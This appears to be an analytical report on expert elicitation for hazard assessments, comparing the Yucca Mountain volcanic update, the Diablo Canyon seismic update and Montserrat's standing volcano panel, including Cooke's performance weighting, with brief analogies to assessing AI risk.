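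DOE could have drilled first and convened the panel afterwards. This would have spared the experts the long break, and DOE could have used the drilling results to decide whether it needed a full panel. The early start did let the experts discuss which data they needed, but one or two workshops might have been enough for that.

The final report is dated September 2, 2008, and is 848 pages long, according to NRC's *Transmittal of Second Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) Report* (2008). DOE sent it to NRC in October and had to resend it in November because the original 180-megabyte file did not meet the rules for electronic submissions, according to Boyle's *Second Transmittal of Report* (2008). The panel's part had taken just under four years, and the report came nine years after the survey that prompted the study.

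In early 2006, without waiting for the update, NRC's commissioners asked their advisory committee on nuclear waste for an analysis of current knowledge that they could use in decisions. The committee's geophysicist, William Hinze, opened a meeting on the draft by warning of "hot button topics", according to the transcript in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste 176th Meeting* (2007). The committee published the review by Hinze and colleagues in February 2008. It took about two years and summarized the competing views instead of producing a new probability.

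### Why the experts started again

DOE "fully restarted" the process, in the words of *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, instead of having the experts change only the number of volcanoes in their old models. It wanted to include a decade of advances in hazard modeling as well as the new field data. Coppersmith, in *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, also calls the update a completely new Level 4 assessment.

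DOE also now wanted probabilities for the next million years as well as the next 10,000, and for eruptions through the repository as well as dikes. The 1996 panel had made no formal estimates beyond 10,000 years, so the new panel had none to amend for the longer period. Four of the original ten experts were no longer on the panel, and the two new members had not built models for the first study.

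Changing one part of an old model can also require changing others. An appendix to *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* contains a new assessment by one expert, apparently Bruce Crowe, who had served on both panels. The expert had revised the definition of a volcanic event since 1996. Several volcanic cones in Crater Flat are about 1.1 million years old, and an expert can count them as separate events or as one event with three or four cones. Counting them as one event lowers the rate but makes each event larger, with more dikes over a longer distance. An expert who changes the definition therefore also has to redo the rates and the dike geometry.

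Better dating helped to show which cones had erupted together. The dating and the drilling also supported a rare type of event that spreads over more than 28 kilometers, which the expert included only in one scenario for the million-year forecast. These findings mattered more to this assessment than any volcanoes the new data added to the count.

### How far the answer moved

The drilling ruled out the worst case. Most of the buried basalt was more than 5 million years old, and the youngest buried group, about 3.9 million years old, lay 20 to 25 kilometers south of the mountain. While the crews were still drilling, *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* correctly predicted that there would be no young volcanoes to the east.

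*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) compares the new distribution with the old one. The new mean is slightly higher than the 1996 mean, which the paper gives as 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the new median is slightly lower.

| | 1996 study | 2008 update |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 8, including 6 from 1996 |
| Time | About 18 months (three years in Hanks and colleagues) | Just under four years |
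| Period covered | 10,000 years | 10,000 and 1,000,000 years |
| Mean per year | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Slightly higher |
| 5th percentile | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 95th percentile | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁷ |

The top of the range doubled, and the range widened from a factor of about 90 to about 170, which suggests that the 1996 range was too narrow. *The impact of new data* links the widening to a broader set of ideas about when and where volcanoes erupt and to more complex models of their shape, influenced in part by the new data. The published sensitivity tests could not have revealed most of this widening, because they changed the number of volcanoes but kept the 1996 models. Such tests are a good way to screen new data that fit into an existing model, but a poor way to screen new theories.

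For the original question, the four-year panel was probably not worth the effort. In January 2008, before the panel's report was ready, the U.S. Department of Energy told NRC that no finding had called the 1996 results into question. DOE had an obvious interest in saying this, but the final numbers mostly support it. The slightly higher mean made little difference to the license. US rules allowed DOE to ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁸ a year, and the 1996 mean was already above that limit, so DOE had to include volcanoes in its safety analysis either way.

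The drilling is easier to justify, because it ruled out a possible tenfold error. Analysts could have rerun the 1996 models with those results and had an updated mean within months. The full panel makes more sense as a way to answer the new questions about eruptions and the next million years, and perhaps to satisfy a regulator that had already turned down a simpler analysis.

The similar means are also weaker evidence for the method than they look. Most of the second panel had sat on the first, and the same team ran both studies. The agreement shows that these experts did not change their minds much, but an independent panel might have reached a different answer.

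### Whether to record changes of mind

NUREG-1563, NRC's 1996 guidance on expert elicitation for nuclear waste, advised considering a formal elicitation when, for example, data were not reasonably obtainable or more than one model could explain the available data. It also recommended that experts explain every revision to their judgments. DOE objected that this would anchor experts to their early views.

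In the 1996 study, the organizers took notes during each interview and drafted a summary. Each expert then corrected the summary, revised it after the last workshop and signed the final version. The report also contains workshop summaries that describe the panel's preliminary interpretations. These partly show how the panel's views developed, but they don't list every change and the reason for it.

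NRC had good reason to want more. Without such a list, an outsider can't easily tell whether experts changed their judgment because of evidence or because of pressure from colleagues or the sponsor. DOE, the sponsor, had two employees on the organizing team, and one of them helped select the experts. Reasons for past changes would also help anyone planning an update see which kinds of evidence changed the experts' minds before.

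Hanks and colleagues later took DOE's side, advising against documenting interim estimates. Their coauthor Coppersmith had led both Yucca Mountain studies, so they were partly defending their own practice. Anchoring is a plausible worry, but nobody seems to have measured the size of its effect in these studies.

As a compromise, the analysts could save each version of an expert's model and its result without asking the expert to defend it. At the end, the expert could write one explanation of the changes that most affected the hazard estimate. This would give reviewers most of what they need with little extra work, though experts may still be a bit more cautious if they know the analysts are keeping their drafts.

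### Why four years did no harm

The hazard stayed practically the same while the experts worked. The 1996 mean estimate implies a chance of about 6 in 100 million that a dike would hit the site during a four-year study. A result that came out three years late still applied to the site because the volcanoes had not changed, although the experts' knowledge did change between 1999 and 2008.

The schedule also allowed for delay, because DOE could not put waste in the mountain until NRC had reviewed its license application. DOE applied in June 2008 based on the earlier work and treated the update as confirmation. That summer, the head of the project expected the repository to open in 2020 at the earliest. If the drilling had found young volcanoes to the east, DOE would have had about 12 years to change the design or give up the site, and nobody would have been exposed to the extra risk in the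 meantime.

AI developers release new models long before anyone could finish a study of this length. A developer could hold back one model until the experts finished, as DOE had to wait for its license, but the experts would still have to account for changes in other models and in how people use them.

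## The eight-month seismic update at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the coast of central California, finished a Level 3 study of the plant's earthquake hazard in March 2015, after about three years and nine months. In 2023 it began an eight-month update, in which a small team kept most of the old model. The Yucca Mountain panel had started over, so Diablo Canyon better shows how much time a sponsor can save by reusing earlier work.

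### When a study needs an update

The US Department of Energy has to check the natural hazard assessments for its nuclear facilities at least every ten years. Other owners may need to do so when new data, models or methods appear. NRC's 2018 guidelines set out a procedure for this. The owner first carries out a Level 1 study, the smallest kind, using everything published since the original. The owner then compares the two studies on six factors:

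1. Have the relevant data, models or methods changed?
2. Do these changes affect the source model or the ground-motion model?
3. Has the mean hazard changed at the annual probabilities used for plant design?
4. Have the technical reasons behind the hazard estimate changed, even if the estimate itself has not?
5. How does the new hazard compare with the shaking that the plant was designed for?
6. Would the resulting risk exceed the safety targets?

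The fourth factor matters because changes can cancel out. If a fault turns out to slip faster but the shaking is weaker than previously thought, the hazard estimate may stay the same even though the original reasons for it were wrong.

The comparison leads to one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | Level of the new work |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many parts of the model need changing, or the changes have large effects | 3 or 4 |
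| Revise | Only a few parts need changing | 2 or 3 |
| Refine | A regional model needs details for a particular site | 2 or 3 |
| Correct | The documentation contains a nontechnical error | None |
| No update | The old study still covers the defensible interpretations | None |

The NRC acknowledges that there are "no explicit rules" for deciding whether a change is significant, and relies on expert judgment and a written record of the reasons. It advises owners and regulators to agree on the risk criteria, preferably before the evaluation starts, but this helps only with the sixth factor.

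The procedure depends on an existing Level 3 or 4 study. The NRC says an owner without one should conduct one rather than start with Level 1.

### Eight months of work

In September 2022 California passed Senate Bill 846, which extended Diablo Canyon's operation by five years beyond its planned closure in 2025 and required an updated seismic assessment. PG&E (2024) gives this schedule:

| Date | Step |
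|---|---|
| April–May 2023 | Feedback from stakeholders; start of data collection |
| June 1 | Official start |
| July 21 | Working meeting on the existing models and the project plan |
| September 19 | First workshop, on new data, methods and models |
| November 7 | Second workshop, on changes to the model |
| December 7 | Presentation of hazard and risk results |
| December 18 | Draft report to reviewers |
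| January 10, 2024 | Deadline for comments |
| February 1 | Final report and the reviewers' closure letter |

The team followed the NRC's flowchart for a Level 1 study. One person was responsible for the source model and two for the ground-motion model, and one of those two also ran the hazard calculations. The team used no outside resource or proponent experts, so the workshops had none of the debates between rival modelers that a Level 3 study requires.

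*Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (Al-Atik, Barber and colleagues, 2024) lists nine contributors. If all nine had worked full time for eight months at the $1,500 a day assumed earlier, their labor would have cost about $2.3 million. Most presumably worked part time, so the actual cost was probably well below that.

The reviewers had 23 days over the Christmas holidays to comment on the draft, and the team then had 12 days to respond. The two members of the participatory review panel knew the subject well. Norman Abrahamson had presented PG&E's hazard results at a public meeting in 2015, and Thomas Rockwell was apparently the lead author of a 1994 study that the model relied on. Their familiarity made a quick review feasible, but it may also have made them less inclined to question the old model. PG&E also had three external reviewers, listed under a risk institute at the University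 of California, Los Angeles.

### Two new slip rates

The offshore Hosgri fault is the most important source of earthquakes for the plant, accounting for about half of the hazard at the shaking frequency used in the plant's risk study (5 cycles per second) and more at lower frequencies. Geologists calculate the fault's slip rate, the average speed at which its two sides move past each other, by dividing the distance a feature has shifted by the feature's age.

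The best site for measuring the fault's slip rate is an underwater slope that the fault has shifted by about 30 meters. In 2015 nobody had dated the slope directly, and PG&E's team gave it a weight of only 0.2 among four sites. Researchers have since taken sediment cores there and found that the slope is about 12,000 years old, which gives a rate of 2.5 millimeters a year. This gave the 2023 team more confidence in the site, and the weighted mean rate for the fault rose from 1.68 to 2.07 millimeters a year.

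The team also slightly lowered the rate for the Los Osos fault, because a new reconstruction of past sea levels implied that the Irish Hills, where the plant stands, are rising more slowly than previously estimated. It adjusted a factor for the timing of earthquakes on the Hosgri fault.

The update kept nearly everything else, including three rival models of the faults around the Irish Hills and their weights, the rules for which faults can break together, and an allowance for unknown faults. It also kept the ground-motion models after a check against newer recordings, including some from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, showed no trend in the errors. The two instruments at the plant had not recorded any new earthquakes suitable for the analysis.

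With so few changes, the analysts did not need to run the whole model again. If a fault slips faster and the mix of large and small earthquakes stays the same, every size of earthquake becomes more frequent in proportion. They could therefore multiply the old hazard curves by constants:

H_new(a) = k₁H₁(a) + k₂H₂(a) + H₀(a).

Here H₁ is the 2015 hazard from the Hosgri fault, H₂ the hazard from the Los Osos fault and H₀ the hazard from all other sources. The factor k₁ was 1.26 and k₂ was slightly below 1. Since the Hosgri fault contributes about half the total hazard, the total should rise by about 13%, and PG&E used 13.5% in its risk study. It recommended 23.3%, the largest increase at any frequency, as a cautious alternative.

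The shaking expected at a given probability rose much less, by about 3% at most frequencies, because hazard curves are steep. If the annual probability of exceeding a shaking level a falls as a⁻⁴, which is roughly consistent with PG&E's numbers, a 13.5% rise in the probability raises the shaking by a factor of 1.135^(1/4), or 1.032. For comparison, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 2015 estimates differed by a factor of three to five.

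In 2018 PG&E had estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or about once in 36,000 years. If the plant's resistance to shaking is unchanged, this frequency rises in proportion to the hazard. Multiplying it by 1.135 gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the cautious factor gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. A full risk calculation could give a different result if PG&E had also changed the plant or its model of the plant.

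### The dispute over thrust faults

On March 4, 2024, a month after the report came out, three campaign groups petitioned NRC to close the plant immediately (*Petition by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth*, 2024). Their expert, Peter Bird, an emeritus professor of geophysics at UCLA, thinks the core damage frequency is about 50 times PG&E's estimate.

In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), Bird argues that PG&E pays too much attention to strike-slip faults, whose sides slide past each other horizontally, and neglects thrust faults, where one block of rock rides over another at a shallow angle. The ground above a thrust fault shakes especially hard, and Bird believes that such faults lie beneath the plant. On January 1, 2024, a magnitude 7.5 thrust earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in Japan, with an average slip of 2 meters. Bird considers the Irish Hills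 a similar setting and estimates that the thrust faults beneath them slip by up to 2.8 millimeters a year in total. At that rate, 2 meters of slip would build up in about 715 years. If every such earthquake damaged the core, the frequency of core damage would be 1/715, or 1.4 × 10⁻³ a year. The chance of core damage over five more years of operation would then be 0.7%, compared with about 0.015% on PG&E's figures.

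NRC denied the petition on June 26, 2025. Its *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025) notes that the 2015 model did include thrust faults. Bird had spoken at one of the study's workshops in 2012, and the team had used parts of Bird's theory in one of its three fault models. The 2015 model's allowance for unknown faults also included shallow thrust faults that could produce earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1.

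The main disagreement is about how fast the thrust faults slip. Old shorelines show that the hills are rising by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters a year, but slip of 2.8 millimeters a year on a fault dipping at 25° would thicken the crust by about 1.2 millimeters a year. Bird can reconcile these figures by assuming that the crust floats on the mantle like an iceberg, so that a root beneath the hills grows 6 meters downward for every meter they rise. Total thickening is then seven times the uplift, so uplift of 0.17 millimeters a year is enough to account for the 1.2 millimeters. Bird's evidence for the root is that gravity is unusually weak over the hills. But the geophysicists who mapped the gravity attribute this to light sediments near the surface, which would remove the need for a root.

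Bird gives two other estimates of the slip rate, one from the displacement of an old rock layer and one from models of satellite position data. NRC finds both unconvincing because the layer's position is very uncertain and the models have low resolution near the plant. It also doubts that surveys could have missed an active fault 70 to 100 kilometers long, the length needed for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

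On this evidence NRC has the better case, and Bird's final step also makes the strong assumption that every such earthquake would cause core damage. But NRC was not a neutral judge, because it had approved the 2015 model in 2016. Its decision mostly defended that model rather than the quick update. It even gave the Hosgri slip rate as 1 to 2 millimeters a year, although PG&E's updated mean was above 2.

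The Noto earthquake happened while the reviewers were reading the draft, almost four weeks after the team presented its results. PG&E later commissioned a comparison of the two regions and sent it to NRC in October 2024. The consultants found large differences between the regions, though they thought the dimensions of the Noto rupture supported some choices in the Diablo Canyon model. NRC took nearly 16 months to decide on the petition, about twice as long as PG&E needed for the assessment.

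### The state panel's objections

California has its own Independent Peer Review Panel, drawn from state and local agencies, which by law must review seismic studies of the plant. The panel attended the workshops for the 2015 study, but PG&E did not include it in the workshops for the update, so its review began only when the report was finished.

Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, approved of the ground-motion work and agreed that the Hosgri fault slips faster than the 2015 model assumed, but considered the report "incomplete". They thought PG&E should have used only the newly dated slope, which gives a slip rate of 2.6 millimeters a year, because features at the other three sites were at least 200,000 years old and the fault may have sped up since. They also criticized PG&E for widening the published uncertainty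 in the slope's displacement by 10 meters at each end without adequate documentation.

PG&E had also left out two relevant studies. One, prepared for NRC in 2016, suggested that slip on the Hosgri fault had been speeding up. The other, from 2021, found a slip rate of 5.6 to 6.7 millimeters a year on the Casmalia fault, 27 kilometers from the plant, compared with 0.5 in the 2015 model. The panel worried more about whether the Casmalia fault's movement carries over to faults closer to the plant than about shaking from the Casmalia fault itself.

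PG&E replied in January 2025 that the assessment fully met the requirements of the 2022 law (*Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Response to California Public Utility Commission*, 2025). It defended the older sites, arguing that an average over hundreds of thousands of years covers more earthquakes and smooths out temporary changes in speed. It had treated the 2016 study only as a check on its own rate because the study made many simplifying assumptions.

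In February 2026, two years after the report came out, Seitz, Dawson and Johnson asked PG&E to document the effect of the higher Hosgri rate, justify its inputs and weights, and evaluate the Casmalia study (*Independent Peer Review Panel Response To PG&E's 2024 Updated Seismic Assessment*). They suspected a bias towards "legacy data" because PG&E had kept older slip rates that also depended on uncertain assumptions.

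PG&E's argument for long averages is reasonable if the fault's speed fluctuates around a stable mean, but not if it has been rising steadily. The panel's complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because a team that excludes a new study for its simplifying assumptions should apply the same standard to older studies. Explaining why it rejected a paper need not take long.

The disagreement over the Hosgri fault changes the result only modestly. With the panel's rate, k₁ would be 1.53 instead of 1.26, and the hazard at 5 cycles per second would be about 27% higher than in 2015. PG&E told a public meeting that the expected shaking would rise by 6% instead of 3%. If PG&E and the panel had agreed in advance to ignore changes below, say, 10%, they could have settled this point quickly. The effect of the Casmalia study is harder to judge because nobody has worked out how much of that fault's movement,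 if any, reaches the faults near the plant.

### Which objections the short process caused

| Objection | Raised by | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on thrust faults | Bird and the petitioners | The 2015 model |
| Slip rates do not come from satellite-based models | Bird | The 2015 model; the 2023 team reviewed newer models and kept the approach |
| Nobody knows which fault geometry is right | State panel | The 2015 model and a lack of fieldwork |
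| Old sites pull down the Hosgri slip rate | State panel | Both; the sites come from 2015, but the 2023 team chose to keep them |
| Two relevant studies left out | State panel | The short process |
| Undocumented change to a published measurement | State panel | The short process |
| Panel excluded from the workshops | State panel | PG&E's choice, not the schedule |
| Noto earthquake left out | Petitioners | The data cut-off, which any study would have |

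The most alarming objections are about the inherited model. A longer update might have given Bird another hearing, but Bird had already had one in 2012, and Al-Atik and colleagues devote a chapter to Bird's more recent testimony. Another workshop would probably not settle whether a thrust fault lies under the plant. The state panel recommends drilling, trenching and offshore surveys for the related question of fault geometry, and these could take years.

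The faults of the short process are smaller and would have been fairly easy to avoid. Under NRC's procedure, a Level 1 study determines whether the old model needs changing, and NRC expects Level 2 or 3 work to change it. PG&E's team revised the slip rates within the Level 1 study. This is defensible if the change was insignificant, but a Level 2 revision would have required the team to contact outside experts. The team could then have asked the researchers who measured the slope whether the wider uncertainty made sense, as the panel suggested in 2026.

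### What the update borrowed

The 2015 study included a hazard curve for each fault, so the team could calculate the effect of a new slip rate by multiplication. The team also knew from the study which inputs mattered most and which evidence the experts had already considered, so it could concentrate its literature search on the eight years since. PG&E did not have to repeat the three public workshops that had produced the range of theories in the model.

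Without the earlier study, one person would have had to build a source model in a few months, with no proponents to defend the alternatives. There would have been no existing model for calculating how much a new Hosgri slip rate changed the hazard. PG&E would have had much more trouble answering the petition, since NRC's reply relied mainly on what the 2015 team had considered and on NRC's own review of that team's work.

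Because the update rescales the old study, it cannot reveal a source of danger that the old model leaves out. The sensitivity tests at Yucca Mountain had the same limit, and it would also apply to AI. Analysts could quickly update a risk estimate if a new system were simply better at a step they had already modeled, but they would have to change the model's structure if the system made a new kind of attack possible.

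An organization that updated its study every year would have less new evidence to read each time and could probably finish in well under eight months. It would still need time for review, which took about six weeks at Diablo Canyon even on a tight schedule.

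## The standing expert panel on the Montserrat volcano

On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, volcanologists have updated the same risk assessment roughly once or twice a year since 1997. They form a standing panel, whose members stay appointed so that it can meet on a schedule or after an event. The volcano could change within weeks, much faster than the faults at Diablo Canyon, which hardly change from one decade to the next.

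The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995, after about 400 quiet years. Its lava was too stiff to flow away, so it piled up in a dome. Parts of it kept collapsing into pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas, ash and rock that kill almost everyone in their path. One of these flows killed 19 people in June 1997 (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015, *Risk assessment case history*). The eruption also destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, lists five phases of dome growth, the last of which ended in February 2010.

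### From improvised elicitations to a committee

In 1976 the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for months for fear of an eruption that never developed, while scientists quarreled in public. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) explains that this episode led Aspinall and Gordon Woo to suggest a formal procedure for the next crisis. They chose Cooke's classical model, a form of performance weighting developed at Delft University of Technology. Scientists on Montserrat held their first elicitations within weeks of the start of the eruption there.

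These elicitations were improvised. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory questioned ten of its own staff and five scientists in Britain for its *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997), and warned readers to regard the method as experimental.

In December 1997, after the deaths and a series of violent explosions, a Risk Assessment Panel appointed by the British government made the first comprehensive assessment. A Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003. It usually met every six months, and the scientists also updated the assessment when the volcano's activity changed significantly. By 2019, the committee was meeting once a year, according to ZJB Radio's *Soufriere Hills Volcano Shows No Significant Change, says SAC*.

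A meeting takes a few days. The 21st ran from November 7 to 10, 2016, according to Discover Montserrat's *Highlights from the 21st SAC Report on Montserrat Volcanic Activity* (2017). The committee publishes a summary of four or five pages and a much longer technical report within a few weeks.

### From probabilities to evacuation zones

At each meeting the committee estimates the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios, including large explosions, dome collapses and sideways blasts, usually for the coming year. An early list separated flows confined to the Tar River valley, on the east side, from flows to the north or west. In a 2013 talk, *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall gave a typical question: how likely is it that the first significant development within a year will be new lava? The panel's median answer was 34.1%, with a 90% range from 6.3% to 66.1%.

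The analysts combine these probabilities with computer models of the flows and census data. In its simplest form, the yearly risk to someone living in a given zone is

risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(flow reaches the zone | scenario) × P(death | flow reaches the zone).

To use invented numbers, if a large collapse has a 5% chance of happening and its flow has a 10% chance of reaching the zone and killing everyone there, the collapse adds 0.5%, or 1 in 200, to the yearly risk. The analysts repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' distributions, which shows how uncertain the result is. They also calculate the probability of ten, a hundred or more deaths, and how much these probabilities would fall if the authorities evacuated a larger area. The assessments of September 2001 and May 2003 both included such a comparison.

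The committee doesn't draw the zones. The observatory gives daily advice and recommends changes in the hazard level, and the island's Governor can order an evacuation. Aspinall and Wadge concede that few if any boundary changes can be traced to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with its estimates. They also report that several flows came closer to populated areas than earlier ones and could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions.

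Montserrat has no agreed limit for tolerable volcanic risk, so risk estimates alone can't determine where to draw a boundary. Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, argue that this makes it impossible to separate the science neatly from the policy. Even a boundary that follows a modeled flow depends on the scientists' inputs, and it can determine whether a household gets insurance.

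The panel can also support relaxing restrictions. Its 29th report suggested that parts of the closed southern zone might now be safe enough for controlled access, according to ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access*.

### How the classical model works

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how the model turns answers to calibration questions into weights. The best calibration questions concern the same subject as the real ones and have answers that will become known shortly after the elicitation. In practice, organizers often have to use unpublished data or questions from a related subject. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.

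Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pₖ and the shares actually observed sₖ. The discrepancy between them over M questions is

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, 2M × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least this large. It is near 1 when the expert's ranges fit the true answers well and near 0 when the mismatch is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

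An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If rₖ is the share of this range that falls in an expert's kth interval, the information score for the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ).

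An expert's overall score is the average of their scores on all questions. On a question with a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The purpose of the cut-off is to ensure that, in the long run, experts do best by stating what they believe. Analysts average the experts' distributions using these weights, and they usually set the cut-off at the level that gives the combined distribution the best score.

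### An example with three experts

In an invented example with no cut-off, three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the probability that a flow will travel more than five kilometers.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
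| Weight | 64% | 36% | 0.3% |
| Estimate for the flow | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The combined estimate is 30% with equal weights and 14% with performance weights. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C has almost no influence on the performance-weighted estimate.

Experts A and B differ in only one answer. If the true value had fallen just inside B's range, B's calibration score would also have been 0.83 and B's weight would have risen from 36% to 60%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences, and consider two experts with scores of 0.83 and 0.39 both well calibrated. With equal information scores, the formula still gives the first expert more than twice the weight of the second.

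Analysts can reduce the differences between the weights by calculating the calibration score as if there had been fewer questions. If they multiply 2M by 0.33 in the example, the weights become 38%, 45% and 17%, and the combined estimate rises to 23%. When Aspinall did this for more than 70 scientists and technical staff who had worked on Montserrat, the ratio between the highest and lowest weights fell from 48,000:1 to 27:1. Stakeholders often find a smaller ratio easier to accept.

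Softer weights seem sensible for Montserrat, where the organizers hurriedly wrote a small set of calibration questions in the first weeks of the crisis. These included the percentage of the world's volcanic deaths caused by pyroclastic flows and the cost of a well-known evacuation. Giving one expert 48,000 times the influence of another because of their answers to such questions would be odd. But how far to soften the weights is also a judgment, and in the example it changes the answer by more than half.

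### How the forecasts compared with events

The panel checked 110 of its scenario probabilities against what happened, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score then compares the forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the baseline).

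A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and anything above 0 beats the baseline.

| Forecasts | Number | Positive skill |
|---|---|---|
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 (81%) |
| Other | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) |

Aspinall and Wadge give 83% for the life-critical forecasts, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. They conclude that the experts clearly outperformed an uninformed forecast and that no event surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for. Some of the failed forecasts were for important life-threatening scenarios, and Aspinall interprets them as a sign of caution.

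The share of positive scores is a weak test. If the baseline is an even chance, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the panel's 34.1% for new lava would have a skill of 0.53 if no lava appeared and −0.74 if it did. Someone who answered 10% to every question would have a skill of 0.96 whenever nothing happened, and most of the disasters on such a list do not happen in a given year. The average skill, measured against how often similar volcanoes produce each kind of event, would be more informative. The published scorecard also doesn't compare performance weights with equal weights, so it is evidence for the panel as a whole but not for the classical model.

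Individual forecasts had mixed results. In March 1997 the experts' mean estimate for the duration of the eruption was 2.4 years, with an upper limit of about 50. Lava returned on and off for almost 13 more years. The observatory had told readers not to take the 2.4 years literally, and the wide range proved more useful because it allowed for a much longer eruption. Early assessments put the chance of a significant explosion at 10%. Such an explosion occurred on September 17, 1996, after a build-up that the scientists did not recognize at the time.

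In the same month of 1997, the scientists lowered their estimate of the probability that Galways Wall, part of the crater rim, would fail catastrophically, because it was crumbling slowly. That side of the volcano collapsed on December 26. The lower estimate may have been reasonable when they made it, since the dome kept growing against the wall afterward. Aspinall and Wadge accept that an assessment is valid only until the next significant event.

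Nobody died in the eruption between June 1997 and their review. This is a good record for the whole system, but it is hard to say how much the panel contributed, because the observatory was also monitoring the volcano every day and most of the population had left.

### Does performance weighting help?

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Hanea and Nane collected the calibration scores of 322 experts from older studies, and 73% were below 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that someone is well calibrated. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal. Of 222 combinations from 74 studies, some weighted equally and some by performance, only 6.7% scored below 0.05.

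They then compared the two kinds of weights in the 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions. Performance weights had clearly better calibration in 32 studies and clearly worse in 5, and in the other 26 the difference was too small to matter. Performance weights also gave more informative distributions in the vast majority of studies. However, the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to calculate the performance weights (an in-sample test), which biases the result in their favor.

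In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a harder test on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all possible splits (45 for a study with ten questions). Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 0.001.

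But the advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, performance weighting had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weighting but about twice the information score. Performance weighting has the higher combined score because the two scores are multiplied. A decision maker who worries most about a range that misses the truth could still prefer equal weights.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had earlier left out one question at a time and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the test then applies those weights to that same question. His objection is fair, but larger test sets reduce the problem.

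Bolger and Rowe (2015) object in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that expertise is very hard to measure well enough to base weights on. Splitting the calibration questions into two parts can't resolve this, because the answers to both parts are known and the real questions may be of a different kind. Hanea and Nane mention another reply by Cooke, that critics should say which further condition for a rational consensus the method violates. Critics shouldn't have to do this, because their objection is about whether the scores predict anything.

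The choice of weights can matter a lot when one expert disagrees strongly with the rest. Aspinall describes a study of deaths in Kuwait from the first Gulf War, in which six experts gave best estimates of 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave an estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90% range from 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth, and the UN commission deciding on reparations rejected the evidence as "not actual data".

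Performance weighting probably gives a modest improvement when there are enough relevant calibration questions. With ten hastily written ones, equal weights are a reasonable choice, though the questions are still worth asking as training.

### Why the panel could work quickly

Aspinall estimates that a study with the classical model takes between one person-month and one person-year in total, and that each expert spends between a few hours and a week on the assessments. The Montserrat committee had seven members in 2022, according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022). A four-day meeting of seven people takes 28 person-days, which is near the bottom of Aspinall's range for the total. At the $1,500 a day assumed for the seismic workshops, that is $42,000. Preparation, the facilitator and the report cost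 extra.

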